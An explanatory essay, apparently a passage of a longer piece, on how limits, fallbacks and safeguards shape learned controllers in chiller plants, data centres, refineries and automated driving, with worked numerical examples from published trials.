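The trials ran for about three months at each site. Control alternated daily between BCOOLER and the existing sequence of operations, so that both ran under similar weather and usage. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller's commands. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, and compared the two controllers only within the same group. The overall saving was the average across all groups, weighted by the hours in each.

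BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the old rules on the university campus and 13% less in the commercial complex. Testing it against those rules is a much stronger design than comparing it with past performance. The rules were also a stronger baseline, because engineers had tuned them while preparing the buildings for the trial. The table shows the different ways in which the four published savings were obtained.

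| System | Reported saving | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recommendations, 2016 | Up to 40% | Cooling energy | The same data centre without recommendations |
| Google's direct control, 2018 | 12%, later about 30% | Power per ton of cooling | Performance before AI control |
| BCOOLER, campus | About 9% | Energy of the chiller plant | Tuned rules on alternate days |
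| BCOOLER, commercial complex | About 13% | Energy of the chiller plant | Tuned rules on alternate days |

Energy savings over a full year might be lower than in either trial, because the trials ran between the warm and cool seasons and missed part of the range of conditions. BCOOLER saved the most in cool weather and at low load. On hot days with a high load it still beat the rule-based controller, but by less, probably because the machines were running close to capacity and there was little left to adjust.

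Weighting by hours may also overstate the savings if the team averaged percentages, the form in which it published the breakdown by weather and load. Suppose BCOOLER saves 12% in 60 mild hours, when the plant would draw 200 kW under the rules, and 5% in 40 hot hours, when it would draw 600 kW. The average weighted by hours is 9.2%. But the plant would have used 36,000 kilowatt-hours under the rules, and BCOOLER saves 2,640 of them, or 7.3%.

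The savings at one site grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues offer three possible reasons: better predictions from more data, corrections to the software, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. They also loosened some of the limits during the work. If they did so during the trial, that would be another reason for the growth, and its effect could not be separated from the effect of learning using the reported figures.

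### Writing the limits

Before the trials, DeepMind and Google worked with Trane and the facility managers to write a new list of everything BCOOLER must not do. It contained 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints, and Luo and colleagues describe it as the best of everyone's knowledge at the time. The managers had never thought about limits in this way. An experienced manager of a plant with fixed rules seldom needs to, because those rules never lead to outlandish actions.

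The simplest entries were ranges. At one site, the flow of condenser water had to lie between 700 and 5,400 gallons per minute, and the cooling-tower setpoint between 40 and 100°F. Other entries were far more complicated. One observation constraint had this form:

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) · (o₁ − l₂))))

Here t₁ is a temperature, and the other symbols stand for sensor readings and for values that a manager had chosen and might change. Luo and colleagues do not identify them further, but the formula resembles a common cooling rule that sets a lower water temperature in warmer weather. Suppose o₁ is the outdoor temperature, and the manager wants water at 48°F when it is 50°F outside (l₁ and l₂) and at 42°F when it is 80°F outside (h₁ and h₂). At 65°F outside, halfway between, the target is 45°F, and the formula allows three degrees more, so the limit is 48°F.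 The outermost term, h₃, is an absolute ceiling. When it is 50°F outside, the target plus three degrees is 51°F, but an h₃ of 50°F would lower the limit to 50°F.

A limit of this kind changes with the weather, and its value at any moment depends on several choices. Few people could tell from the formula that changing the three-degree allowance to four would loosen the limit on most days but not on the coldest, when the absolute ceiling applies.

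While checking the records, the team found sensors whose units differed from those of the constants in the constraints, so even a correct limit could fail. If a limit of 45 were meant in degrees Fahrenheit but the sensor reported Celsius, water at 10°C (50°F) would be too warm but would read as 10 and pass. Only water above 113°F would violate the limit. If instead a ceiling of 7 were meant in Celsius and the sensor reported Fahrenheit, every reading would be a violation and somebody would notice within minutes. The team also found missing data, sensors stuck at one value and physically impossible readings. It drew up a checklist from these problems, which made the work at the second site much quicker.

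### Limits that conflicted or were too tight

With the finished list of limits in place, BCOOLER unexpectedly sent no command in some control cycles. The engineers traced this to combinations of limits that ruled out every candidate command.

Limits that are each reasonable can still conflict. Suppose the list requires two condenser pumps whenever two chillers run, at least 2,000 gallons per minute through each pump, and no more than 3,500 gallons per minute in total while only one cooling tower is available. On a hot day, the building may need two chillers while the other towers are out for cleaning. The limits then require at least 4,000 gallons per minute but allow at most 3,500, so no permitted command can run both chillers. Somebody has to decide which limits the plant really needs. Luo and colleagues settled such conflicts with Trane and the facility managers, and call the process error-prone.

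The team found that other limits were too tight when it compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rules. Several times, the rules had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have taken if the list had allowed it. The team and Trane relaxed those limits.

The old rules' record is good evidence that an action is tolerable, but only in the circumstances where the rules used it. Suppose the rules let the condenser flow drop very low for a few minutes while a chiller starts, and the list forbids a flow that low. If the engineers lower the limit, BCOOLER may hold the flow there all afternoon because that saves pumping energy. A safer correction would permit the low flow only while a chiller starts. Luo and colleagues do not report whether the relaxed limits had such conditions.

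The old rules also broke some of the observation constraints. Luo and colleagues concluded that these limits had been too tight and corrected them with Trane. That may be right, since a building can run for years at a temperature slightly above what its managers would specify without anyone complaining. But the managers may have specified what they wanted, and the plant had never delivered it. Choosing between these explanations takes judgement about the building, because the sensor data can't show which is right.

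In the trial, BCOOLER met its observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the old rules did, so the occupants were probably no worse off than before. But it still missed some of them, and the team measured both controllers against a list of constraints that had changed to fit what the plant could do.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

A limit that is too tight has noticeable effects, because the controller stops or saves less than it could, or both controllers violate the limit. A missing limit has no noticeable effect until the controller does something the limit would have prevented. The team looked for bad limits by investigating empty cycles and comparing decisions with the old rules, but neither method was designed to find missing limits.

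Fixed rules can hide these gaps for years. The old sequence, for example, never varied the condenser-water setpoint. If the chillers at such a plant could not tolerate condenser water below a certain temperature, a setpoint safely above it would never have revealed the problem, and a manager might not think to mention it. A learned controller that saves energy by cooling this water further would push the temperature toward that minimum, with no limit to keep it from going lower.

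For the rest, the project relied on the managers to recognise a bad situation when they saw one. Luo and colleagues found some problems only by watching BCOOLER's performance closely, and they report no accident or damage in the trials. The two trials lasted about six months in total, long enough to find frequent problems but not rare ones.

### Returning to the old rules

The old sequence of operations was the default at both sites. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the plant ignored them until an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. From then on, control could go back to the rules in three ways:

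- automatically, if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount;
- automatically, if it produced no command, whether because of a software bug or because the limits conflicted;
- manually, if either the DeepMind and Google team or the provider of the building management system was uncomfortable with its recommendations.

An uneasy engineer on either side could shut down BCOOLER, the learned controller, but only Trane could switch it back on after a manual shutdown. The engineer didn't have to show that a limit had been broken, so the switch also gave some protection against problems that the list of limits didn't cover.

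Unlike a Simplex monitor, the automatic return for a broken limit acted only after a violation had grown too large. That is reasonable for comfort limits, but not for a limit whose first violation destroys a machine. Somebody also had to choose the "tolerable amount", which effectively set a second, looser limit behind the written one.

When the plant dropped BCOOLER and returned to the rules, the engineers looked for the cause, and in some cases they found bad sensor data that their automatic checks had missed. Those checks could also fill a short gap in a sensor's readings with an earlier value, so that the controller could keep running. The engineers set how old that value could be. Allowing older values meant fewer interruptions, but the controller might then rely on outdated readings.

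Alternating days also tested the fallback, though the trial's designers may not have intended this. Every second day, the old rules took over a plant that BCOOLER had been running, so each site had dozens of handovers in three months. Few plants test their fallback so often. But these handovers were planned and the sensors were working, so they are weaker evidence about a switch in the middle of a fault. A plant that stops alternating after a successful trial also loses this regular test.

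## What have other plants and data centres shown?

BCOOLER learned partly by trying new commands on working chillers. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller trained only on records of past operation, because the researchers considered such experiments nearly impossible in a working data centre. During 2024 they ran it for more than 2,000 hours in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China.

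Each room had 10 or 11 cooling units. These blow air across cold-water coils and into the cold aisles, the passages from which the servers draw air. Every five minutes, the learned controller set the fan speed and water valve of each unit it controlled. Before the trial, each unit had its own PID controller.

The data centre's operator first allowed learned control of four cooling units in each room, then six, and finally all of them. The table shows the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

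| Units under learned control | Test periods in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PID only) | 14 daytime hours, 5–6 May | 4.3 to 4.4% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 21.5 daytime hours, 7–9 May | 3.6 to 3.7% | 5.2% |
| 6 | Six days, late September | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| All | 24 hours in November (A), 55 hours from 30 October (B) | 3.4% | 4.9% |

Zhan and colleagues calculated savings of 14 to 21% from these ratios. The highest figures are the least certain, because they compare full days in autumn with a few daytime hours in May. A pair of two-week runs in Room B gives better evidence. The learned controller ran four units in the second half of June, and PID control ran the same units in the first half of July. The learned controller used less energy at every level of server load.

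The percentages cover only the cooling units, not the chillers, pumps and towers that supply their cold water. The policy saved energy by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly. A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so a fan running 7% slower uses about 20% less power. Opening the valves could have shifted some of the load to the chillers, but Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in pump speed or water temperature when the learned controller took over. In Room B, the units' power fell from about 37 to 30 kW while the servers drew about 600 kW, so the saving was roughly 1% of the servers' power.

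Most of the saving came with the first four units. Extending learned control to the rest added three to six percentage points, some of which may be due to the season. It also left no units under PID control that could keep cooling part of the room if the learned controller failed.

### Where the 25°C limit acted

The cold aisles had to stay at or below 25°C. Zhan and colleagues put this limit into the reward as a fixed penalty. For each sensor reading T, the penalty is proportional to

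ln(1 + e^(T − 25))

With T in degrees Celsius, this comes to 0.13 at 23°C, 0.31 at 24°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 1.31 at 26°C. The penalty starts to rise before the limit and doesn't jump there, so it doesn't train the policy to stop at 25°C in particular.

The team set the weight on this penalty with a scaling rule, so nobody had to decide how much energy a degree of overheating was worth. They divided each term of the reward by its average in the old records, so that fan speed, valve opening and temperature all counted about equally.

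Training also pulled the policy towards the recorded commands. A single parameter, which the team tuned between 2.5 and 10, set the strength of this pull, and Zhan and colleagues found that weakening it somewhat could save more energy. The recorded commands came from conventional control of the same rooms, so the pull probably helped to keep the rooms cool. It was in effect part of the envelope, although an operator checking the temperature limit would not see it.

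The researchers describe no shield or automatic fallback between the policy and the cooling units. They inspected candidate policies before putting one into service, and their software averaged each command with the previous four. Averaging prevents sudden jumps but delays the response to an emergency. If the policy raises a fan from 50% to 100%, the fan goes to 60% at first and reaches full speed 20 minutes later. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may not ensure safety under some special conditions and suggest adding dedicated constraints in future work.

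No violations were observed in the production rooms, where the cold aisles stayed well below 25°C. The PID controllers also kept within the limit during the two-week comparison. If violations happened at random, 2,000 hours without one would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 13 a year. Every unit was under learned control for only a small part of that time.

In a smaller experiment, the team built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, lowered the limit to 22°C, and ran each of several controllers for six hours at each of three server loads. Two other learned methods, CCA and CQL, saved energy but did badly at keeping the cold aisle within the limit. The team's own controller had no violations. This limit was tight enough to show differences between the controllers, whereas in the production rooms both the old and the new controller stayed within their limits.

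The team also retrained its policy with the temperature penalty multiplied by five and by ten. The cold aisle stayed within the limit in every run, and energy use hardly changed. At low load, the cooling unit's energy use was 29.7% of the servers' with the original penalty, 29.4% with five times the penalty and 31.0% with ten times. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the reward needs little tuning, but the results may also mean that the penalty had little influence on these policies. If the controller had been saving energy by letting the air warm up towards the limit, a tenfold penalty should have made it cool noticeably more. Each run lasted only six hours, which is too short to show which explanation is right.

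### Reports from companies

Three companies have described learned control of their own plants in less detail. The trade magazine Hydrocarbon Engineering reported in October 2025 on the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where the control-system maker Yokogawa had installed several coordinated learning agents. The data-centre operator Equinix described its system in a May 2026 article by one of its engineering directors (Benitez, *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*). Meta described its airflow control in September 2024.

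| | Fadhili | Equinix | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Removal of acid gases from natural gas | Temperature and humidity of the air supply | Amount of air the fans supply |
| How limits act | Simulator training, then the plant's existing safety functions | A gateway blocks unsafe recommendations | Simulator training, fixed range for temperature and humidity |
| Compared with | Not stated | Not stated | The previous airflow rule |
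| Reported saving | 10 to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | 900 MWh a year in Frankfurt, 10% better PUE in Singapore | 20% less fan energy and 4% less water in one pilot region |
| Violations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Temperatures never out of range |

At Fadhili, a liquid called amine absorbs the acid gases, and steam then heats the amine to drive out the gases so that the plant can reuse it. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, checked their reliability, and introduced them in three phases. The agents run inside the plant's existing control system, whose safety functions still apply. This is sensible because those functions don't depend on what the agents have learned.

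But such functions normally guard against dangerous conditions, and a gas plant must also meet purity limits for its product. Using less steam generally leaves more acid gas in the amine, which can bring the treated gas closer to its purity limit. Hydrocarbon Engineering reports steadier operation and fewer manual interventions, but gives no purity figures. The detailed evaluation was still under way.

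Meta gave its learned controller a single setting, the airflow setpoint, and left the conventional loops for temperature and humidity in place. The air has to stay between 65 and 85°F and between 13 and 80% relative humidity. Meta trained the controller in a physics-based simulator, which could include conditions missing from the records, such as unusual weather. The controller's behaviour in those conditions depends on the simulator being right. The pilot began in 2021 and covers several years and a wide range of weather, so its average savings are more persuasive than those of a short trial. However, the permitted temperature range is wide enough that staying within it may have been easy.

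The Equinix model makes small changes to the airflow and learns from the effect on energy use. Each recommendation passes through a gateway, which is a shield placed after the policy. The gateway also feeds each rejection back to the model, which learns to avoid similar recommendations. Benitez presents the lack of human involvement as an advantage, since technicians have no time to watch dashboards. The gateway therefore has to catch mistakes that a technician might once have noticed.

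The feedback makes the number of rejections hard to interpret. Suppose the gateway blocks 50 recommendations a day in the first month and none in the sixth. The model may have found better settings well inside the permitted range, or it may have learned where the limit is and now runs the plant just inside it. In the second case, the limit still determines how the plant runs, even though the gateway blocks no commands. Equinix has not published the number of rejections. The studies of shields described earlier suggest that a model trained this way could still be unsafe without its gateway.

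### An earlier trial on a Google server floor

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reported a trial with more explicit limits. The controller set fan speeds and water valves on a Google server floor with dozens of cooling units. It learned a linear model of the floor from three hours of random changes to these settings.

Each command had to stay within a range based on past operation, and could change by only a limited amount every 30 seconds. The software cut off any random step that would have gone beyond the range, so these limits always held. Temperature and air pressure had target values instead, and the controller minimised a penalty that grew as readings moved away from them.

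The three hours of exploration produced a better controller than a week of PID records with 56 times as much data. This supports Luo and colleagues' finding that operation under the old rules left little usable evidence about other commands. Zhan and colleagues, whose records had the same weakness, instead built physical symmetries and the layout of the room into their model.

Lazic and colleagues compared one day of learned control with a week of PID control. With the same temperature targets, the learned controller cost 6% less to run. It saved about 9% when it regulated the cold-aisle temperature directly. But the PID controllers were cheaper at low server load with cool incoming water.

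These comparisons counted only moments when temperature and pressure were close to their targets. In the direct comparison with PID control, this excluded about a quarter of each controller's data. The exclusion is reasonable for comparing costs, since a controller that cooled too little would otherwise look cheaper to run. But the excluded moments matter most for judging whether a controller keeps to its limits. The PID controllers also held the temperature closer to its target.

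The controller used the median reading of each local group of sensors, so that one broken sensor could not distort the result. But the median also hides a single hot spot. If three sensors read 24, 24 and 29°C, their median is 24°C, and the controller does not respond to the higher temperature at the third location.

### What companies and researchers leave out

Results from working plants are still rare. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, examined 28 studies of control methods for data centres. Eighteen tested their methods only in simulation or on recorded data, two used a test installation or field trial, and three reported results from a production facility. The other five had no controller in operation. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so individual counts may be wrong, but the first group is clearly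 the largest. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) says the use of deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres is still at an early stage. Even BCOOLER's results come from what Rawat calls two live field experiments rather than a long-term deployment.

Companies probably run more learned controllers than these counts suggest, because, as Ullah and colleagues point out, industry publishes few of its results. The published results are likely to be the better ones, since a company has more reason to announce a 20% saving than an overheated server room. Zhan and colleagues published far more detail than Equinix or Aramco, but Global Data Solutions, an interested partner, helped to fund the work, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

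Ullah and colleagues found that studies often don't specify their baseline and that only research on safe reinforcement learning reports violations. None of the 28 control studies counted water use, although evaporative cooling can save electricity by using more water. Meta is unusual in reporting both electricity and water use.

None of the deployments in this section comes with a log of how often a limit changed a command, how close the plant came to its limits, or who altered them. Without such a log, a report of "no violations" is hard to interpret. Suppose three server rooms start the year with a limit of 25°C and a shield to enforce it:

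| Room | Highest temperature | Commands blocked per day | Change to the limit | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5°C | 0 | None | 0 |
| 2 | 24.9°C | 40 | None | 0 |
| 3 | 26.4°C | 0 | Raised to 27°C in July, before the hottest day | 0 |

The operators of all three rooms could truthfully report no violations. In Room 1, removing the limit would have changed nothing that year. In Room 2, the controller regularly proposes commands that the shield classifies as unsafe, so a fault in the shield could quickly overheat the servers. Room 3 had no violations only because somebody moved the limit.

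To find out whether a limit changed what a controller did, the operator has to know what would have happened without it. A log of blocked commands helps when a separate check enforces the limit. When the limit is only a penalty in the reward, as in Zhan's server rooms, there are no blocked commands to count, so engineers would have to retrain the policy without the penalty and test it somewhere safe. The production record is good evidence that Zhan's policy suited those two rooms in 2024, but it can't show whether the penalty would restrain the policy when cooling was scarce.

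### Testing limits by breaking the controller

Engineers can also cause a fault deliberately and measure the damage with and without the safeguard. In *SOL*, Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) did this for small learning programs that manage servers in Microsoft's cloud. One of them learns when to run a processor above its normal speed, which helps some tasks but wastes power on others.

The SOL framework requires developers to write several safeguards for such a program. It discards impossible sensor readings, checks whether the model's decisions bring the expected benefit, and gives every prediction an expiry time. If a check fails or no fresh prediction arrives, the processor returns to its normal speed. A separate check monitors the final effect on the server, whatever the state of the model.

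| Fault | Effect without the safeguard | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model always chooses the highest speed | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| 5% of readings are impossible values | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| Predictions arrive 30 seconds late | 36% more power | 3% more power |

These figures show how much each safeguard contributes, which a record of normal operation can't show. The first row comes from a task limited by disk speed, where a faster processor is useless. Wang and colleagues also tested the same broken model on a task that always benefits from a faster processor, and it performed well. The results from that task alone would not have revealed that the controller no longer responded to its data.

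The tests ran on a single server, and the team chose the faults itself, so the results give little evidence about failures that nobody anticipated. Faults are also easier to test on a server than on a chiller or a gas plant. But operators could run many of the same tests in a simulator or a small test room like Zhan's. They could freeze a temperature reading, for example, or force the policy to choose the lowest fan speed, and then publish how far the temperature rose before a safeguard acted.

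## How much of the plant's behaviour is decided by the choice of limits?

A controller that minimises cost often runs the plant exactly on one of its limits. If warmer water is always cheaper and the ceiling is 45°F, the controller will normally keep the water at 45°F. The facility manager may have meant that ceiling as the warmest the water should ever get, at a time when the old rules kept the water at 43°F. The new controller removes the two-degree margin between normal operation and the limit.

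### When a limit binds

Whether this happens depends on the shape of the cost. Suppose that a plant with chilled water at temperature T (in °F) draws this much power, in kilowatts:

P = 320 − 6 · (T − 40) + k · (T − 40)²

The second term is the chiller's saving, 6 kW for each degree of warmer water. The third is the extra pumping power, because warmer water must flow faster to carry away the same heat. The constant k is small when the building needs little cooling and large when it needs a lot. Without a ceiling, the plant draws the least power at T = 40 + 3/k.

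| k | Cheapest temperature without a ceiling | With a ceiling of 45°F | With a ceiling of 46°F | Power saved by the higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | As warm as possible | 45°F | 46°F | 6.0 kW |
| 0.3 | 50°F | 45°F | 46°F | 2.7 kW |
| 1 | 43°F | 43°F | 43°F | None |

When k is 0 or 0.3, the ceiling is binding, so whoever sets it also sets the water temperature. When k is 1, the balance between chiller and pumps determines the temperature, and raising the ceiling to 60°F would have no effect. The last column shows roughly what the multiplier λ measures in constrained training.

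In this example, the 45°F ceiling binds whenever k is below 0.6, which can happen on some days and not on others. A ceiling that had no effect during a test in a hot August week may set the temperature for most of October.

Oil refineries have long used model predictive controllers that optimise the plant's operation. Engineers fit the controller's model to plant tests, and the model is not normally retrained continually as BCOOLER's was. Many of these controllers contain a linear program, an optimiser in which cost and limits are all straight-line functions of the settings. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues point out in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* that the solution of a linear program always lies on limits. With two settings, the permitted combinations form a shape with straight edges, and the cheapest combination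 is a corner where two limits meet. A modest change in energy prices usually leaves the plant at the same corner, but moving either limit changes the plant's operating point at once.

Human operators usually keep the plant further from its limits than these controllers do, partly because it is hard to hold a plant against five or ten limits at once. In Hebert's *Under the Hood with MPC* (2012), an engineer who installs the controllers describes using them to "push the process against its multiple constraints simultaneously and continuously". This increases output but reduces the margin for error. *Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003), which draws on visits to more than five refineries, warns that a plant held against several limits can deteriorate quickly when one of the optimiser's assumptions fails. Operators then typically switch the optimiser off and have to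 start the recovery with the plant still at those limits.

BCOOLER's objective was nonlinear. For instance, the best condenser-water temperature can lie well inside the permitted range, because chiller power trades off against cooling-tower power. Luo and colleagues do not report how many of the 83 limits were binding at once. But they describe times when BCOOLER raised the supply water temperature as far as a 45°F limit allowed, so at least that limit sometimes set the temperature.

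### One standard deviation

The water temperature depends on both the 45°F limit and the margin BCOOLER left below it, which was one standard deviation. If that margin is 0.4°F and warmer water is cheaper, the program will pick a command with a predicted peak of 44.6°F.

If 0.4°F were also the true standard deviation of the prediction error, and the errors were normally distributed around zero, the actual peak would exceed 45°F after about 16% of such commands. The table shows how this percentage changes with the number of standard deviations added.

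| Standard deviations added | Highest predicted peak allowed | Chance that the actual peak exceeds 45°F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0°F | 50% |
| 1 | 44.6°F | 16% |
| 2 | 44.2°F | 2.3% |
| 3 | 43.8°F | 0.1% |

If every command were on the edge of the limit, the water would get too warm in about 15 of the day's 96 quarter-hours with a margin of one standard deviation, and in about two of them with a margin of two. The operators' list would show 45°F in both cases. The risk is higher when a command is on the edge of several limits. With three limits, independent errors and a margin of one standard deviation on each, the chance of breaking at least one limit is about 40%.

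These percentages are only illustrations, because BCOOLER's standard deviation measured the spread of the networks' predictions, which need not match the size of their errors. All ten networks were trained on the same data, so they could all make the same error. A command on the edge would break the limit 31% of the time if the true errors were twice as large as the spread, and 2.3% of the time if they were half as large.

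BCOOLER compared up to 100,000 candidate commands to find the one that would use the least energy, and some passed the check only because the networks had underestimated their effect on the water. Where warmer water takes less energy, these commands also tend to use the least, so the search favours them and can make a breach more likely. However, many commands were probably far from any limit, and BCOOLER broke its observation constraints about as often as the old rules did. One standard deviation may therefore have been a reasonable choice for those buildings, but no one could have judged that from the 24 written limits alone.

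The published algorithm uses the same number, α, to multiply the standard deviation in the check on limits, the penalty for uncertain energy predictions, and the bonus for uncertain commands during exploration. An engineer who raised α from 1 to 2 to protect the water temperature would also make BCOOLER less likely to choose uncertain commands in ordinary decisions and more likely to choose them when exploring. Since one α covers all 24 observation constraints, a limit that protects a machine has the same multiplier as one that keeps shoppers comfortable.

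### Fifteen minutes and a tolerable amount

BCOOLER checked its predictions only for the next 15 minutes. That is long enough for water flow, which reaches a new setpoint within about five minutes, but it may be too short for slower effects. Suppose the water is warming by 0.1°F per minute under a low-energy command, and the chillers need 20 minutes to stop the rise. For simplicity, this example ignores the allowance for disagreement.

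Until the water reaches 43.5°F, the program predicts no violation within 15 minutes, so it keeps sending the cheap command. Above 43.5°F, no command can stop the rise in time to prevent a violation, so the program has none it may send and control returns to the old rules. Even if those rules respond at once, the water reaches 45.5°F. With a horizon of 30 minutes, the program would have rejected the cheap command at 42°F, and the water would have peaked at 44°F.

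A longer horizon makes forecasts less certain, so the program has to leave a larger margin. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a single horizon may not suit every prediction, and that some of their observation constraints needed planning over several steps while others needed only one.

The choice of horizon also depends on how often the sensors report. The system recorded data every five minutes, so the peak over 15 minutes was the highest of a few recorded values and could miss a short spike between them.

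When BCOOLER broke a limit, the plant returned to the old rules automatically only if the violation exceeded a tolerable amount, which Luo and colleagues do not specify. The program aimed for 44.6°F, and the written limit was 45°F. If the tolerable amount was 1°F, the automatic switch would happen only above 46°F. If the tolerance also ignored how long a violation lasted, the water could stay at 45.9°F all afternoon without triggering the switch.

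A manager who wanted colder water could lower the written limit to 44°F, which would also lower the switching point to 45°F. If BCOOLER then kept dropping out and an engineer raised the tolerance to 2°F to stop the interruptions, the switching point would be back at 46°F. The stricter written limit would still affect which commands BCOOLER chose, but the automatic switch would give no more protection than at the start.

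### The thermometer named in the limit

Luo and colleagues give an example in which the choice of sensor changed the plant's behaviour by two degrees. Each chiller adjusted its cooling until its own sensor, which measured the water leaving it, matched the setpoint. The water then flowed into a common pipe, where another sensor measured the supply temperature. The 45°F limit applied to this sensor.

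The chiller's sensor and the one in the common supply pipe should have agreed closely, but the chiller's read 2°F higher. When the chiller was set to 45°F, the water in the pipe read 43°F. BCOOLER learned this relationship from the data and set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply reading to exactly 45°F. The 47°F setpoint was also within the permitted range.

Luo and colleagues count this among the improvements that BCOOLER discovered. They are right if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one, because the old setting would then have made the water colder than necessary. But a two-degree difference between the sensors doesn't show which one is wrong.

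| Fault | Actual water temperature with the chiller set to 47°F | Supply reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reads 2°F too high | 45°F | 45°F |
| Supply sensor reads 2°F too low | 47°F | 45°F |
| Chiller sensor 1°F too high, supply sensor 1°F too low | 46°F | 45°F |

BCOOLER would learn the same relationship and send the same command in all three cases, and the log would show no violation. If the supply sensor is faulty, the program has in effect raised the limit to 47°F without anyone deciding to.

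Sensor errors that raise energy use are easier to notice than those that lower it. If the supply sensor drifts upwards, the controller makes the water too cold, energy use rises, and somebody may investigate. Downward drift makes the water warmer and reduces energy use, which looks like an improvement.

Repairing a sensor can also cause trouble. Suppose the chiller's sensor was the faulty one and a technician corrects it. A setpoint of 47°F now produces water at 47°F, but the networks were trained on data in which it produced 45°F. Even with daily retraining, BCOOLER's predictions could reflect the old error for some time, because most of its data would predate the repair.

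An engineer could apply the limit to both sensors. The chiller's setpoint would then be at most 45°F, which is safe if either sensor is right but gives up the saving if the chiller's own sensor reads too high. A better solution is to check both sensors against a reference thermometer before letting the controller use the difference between them.

### The following distance of an automated car

BCOOLER's assumptions were spread over a list of limits, an algorithm and a table of settings. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated driving with explicit assumptions. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. The rules don't depend on how the car plans its route, so they can serve as an envelope around a learned planner.

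One of the rules sets the minimum distance to the car ahead. It assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The car behind may still be accelerating for a short response time before it brakes too, and it must stop without a collision. The required gap is

d = v · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v + a · ρ)² / (2 · b) − w² / (2 · B)

or zero if this is negative. Here

- v and w are the speeds of the car behind and the car ahead,
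- ρ is the response time of the car behind,
- a is its greatest acceleration during that time,
- b is the braking it will at least achieve afterwards,
- B is the hardest braking assumed for the car ahead.

The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead.

In this example, two cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s² by the car ahead. The table shows the result for two assumptions about the following car's brakes.

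| Assumed braking, b | Before braking | While braking | Car ahead stops in | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 12.8 m | 84.5 m | 39.1 m | 58 m |
| 6 m/s² | 12.8 m | 56.3 m | 39.1 m | 30 m |

Changing this assumption almost halves the required gap. If every car is five metres long and keeps exactly that gap, a lane can carry about 1,420 cars an hour with the lower figure and 2,570 with the higher one. In heavy traffic, rewarding a planner for progress favours following as closely as the rule permits, so the actual gap would often be the required one.

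Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car responding as the rule requires will never hit the car ahead, provided the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the model is safe and optimal for motion along the lane. Such a proof holds for both 58 metres with b = 4 and 30 metres with b = 6, so it can't be used to choose between them.

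A wrong assumption about braking can cause a serious collision. Suppose the car keeps a 30-metre gap because its designers assumed it could brake at 6 m/s², but on a wet road it manages only 4 m/s². In the worst case the rule considers, it hits the stopped car ahead at about 15 m/s (54 km/h).

The guarantee also fails if the car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s², and the car behind cannot determine how good the other's brakes are. Designers could allow for any braking by assuming the car ahead can stop instantly. With b = 4, the gap would then be 97 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because it would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

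They propose that regulators set these values, with different figures for human and robotic drivers and for wet or icy roads. This is sensible because a manufacturer that assumes strong brakes can offer a faster and less hesitant car. The values also affect who is to blame for an accident, since the rules are meant to formalise the legal duty of care, and a driver who responds properly is not responsible under them. If the car ahead brakes at 9 m/s² when the agreed maximum is 8, the car behind may hit it without having broken the rule.

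### Refinery operators who steer by moving limits

If a binding limit determines how the plant runs, people can steer the plant by moving that limit. Refinery operators do this routinely. In *The MPC Elucidator* (2002, reprinted in Johnsen's *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, 2011), Stephanie Guerlain, Greg Jamieson, Peter Bullemer and Ronald Blair analysed how operators monitor, understand and adjust optimising controllers. They found that the usual displays, tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not support this work effectively.

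The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants* summarise a case in which a typical controller adjusted six to eight settings, mostly valves, to keep 20 to 30 measured quantities within limits. The redesigned display distinguished operators' limits from engineers' hard limits, although the two could coincide.

A sample screen in the notes shows why steering this way is difficult. The temperature is 579.3, with limits of 400 and 600. The optimiser is set to raise it, yet the long-run target is only 581.4. Presumably another limit is holding the temperature down, but the screen doesn't show which one. An operator who lowered the upper limit from 600 to 590 to cool the unit would see no change. Lowering it to 575 would make it binding, and the optimiser would have to find a new solution for the whole unit.

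That solution may surprise the operator. Elnawawi and colleagues give an example with two settings in which tightening one limit makes the optimiser move one of the settings in the opposite direction. In a refinery, the optimiser could cut the flow of raw material when the operator only wanted to keep a pressure within its limits. The controller on one unit of the Burnaby refinery in Canada has 64 measured quantities to control and 44 inputs, so the cause of such a move can be hard to trace.

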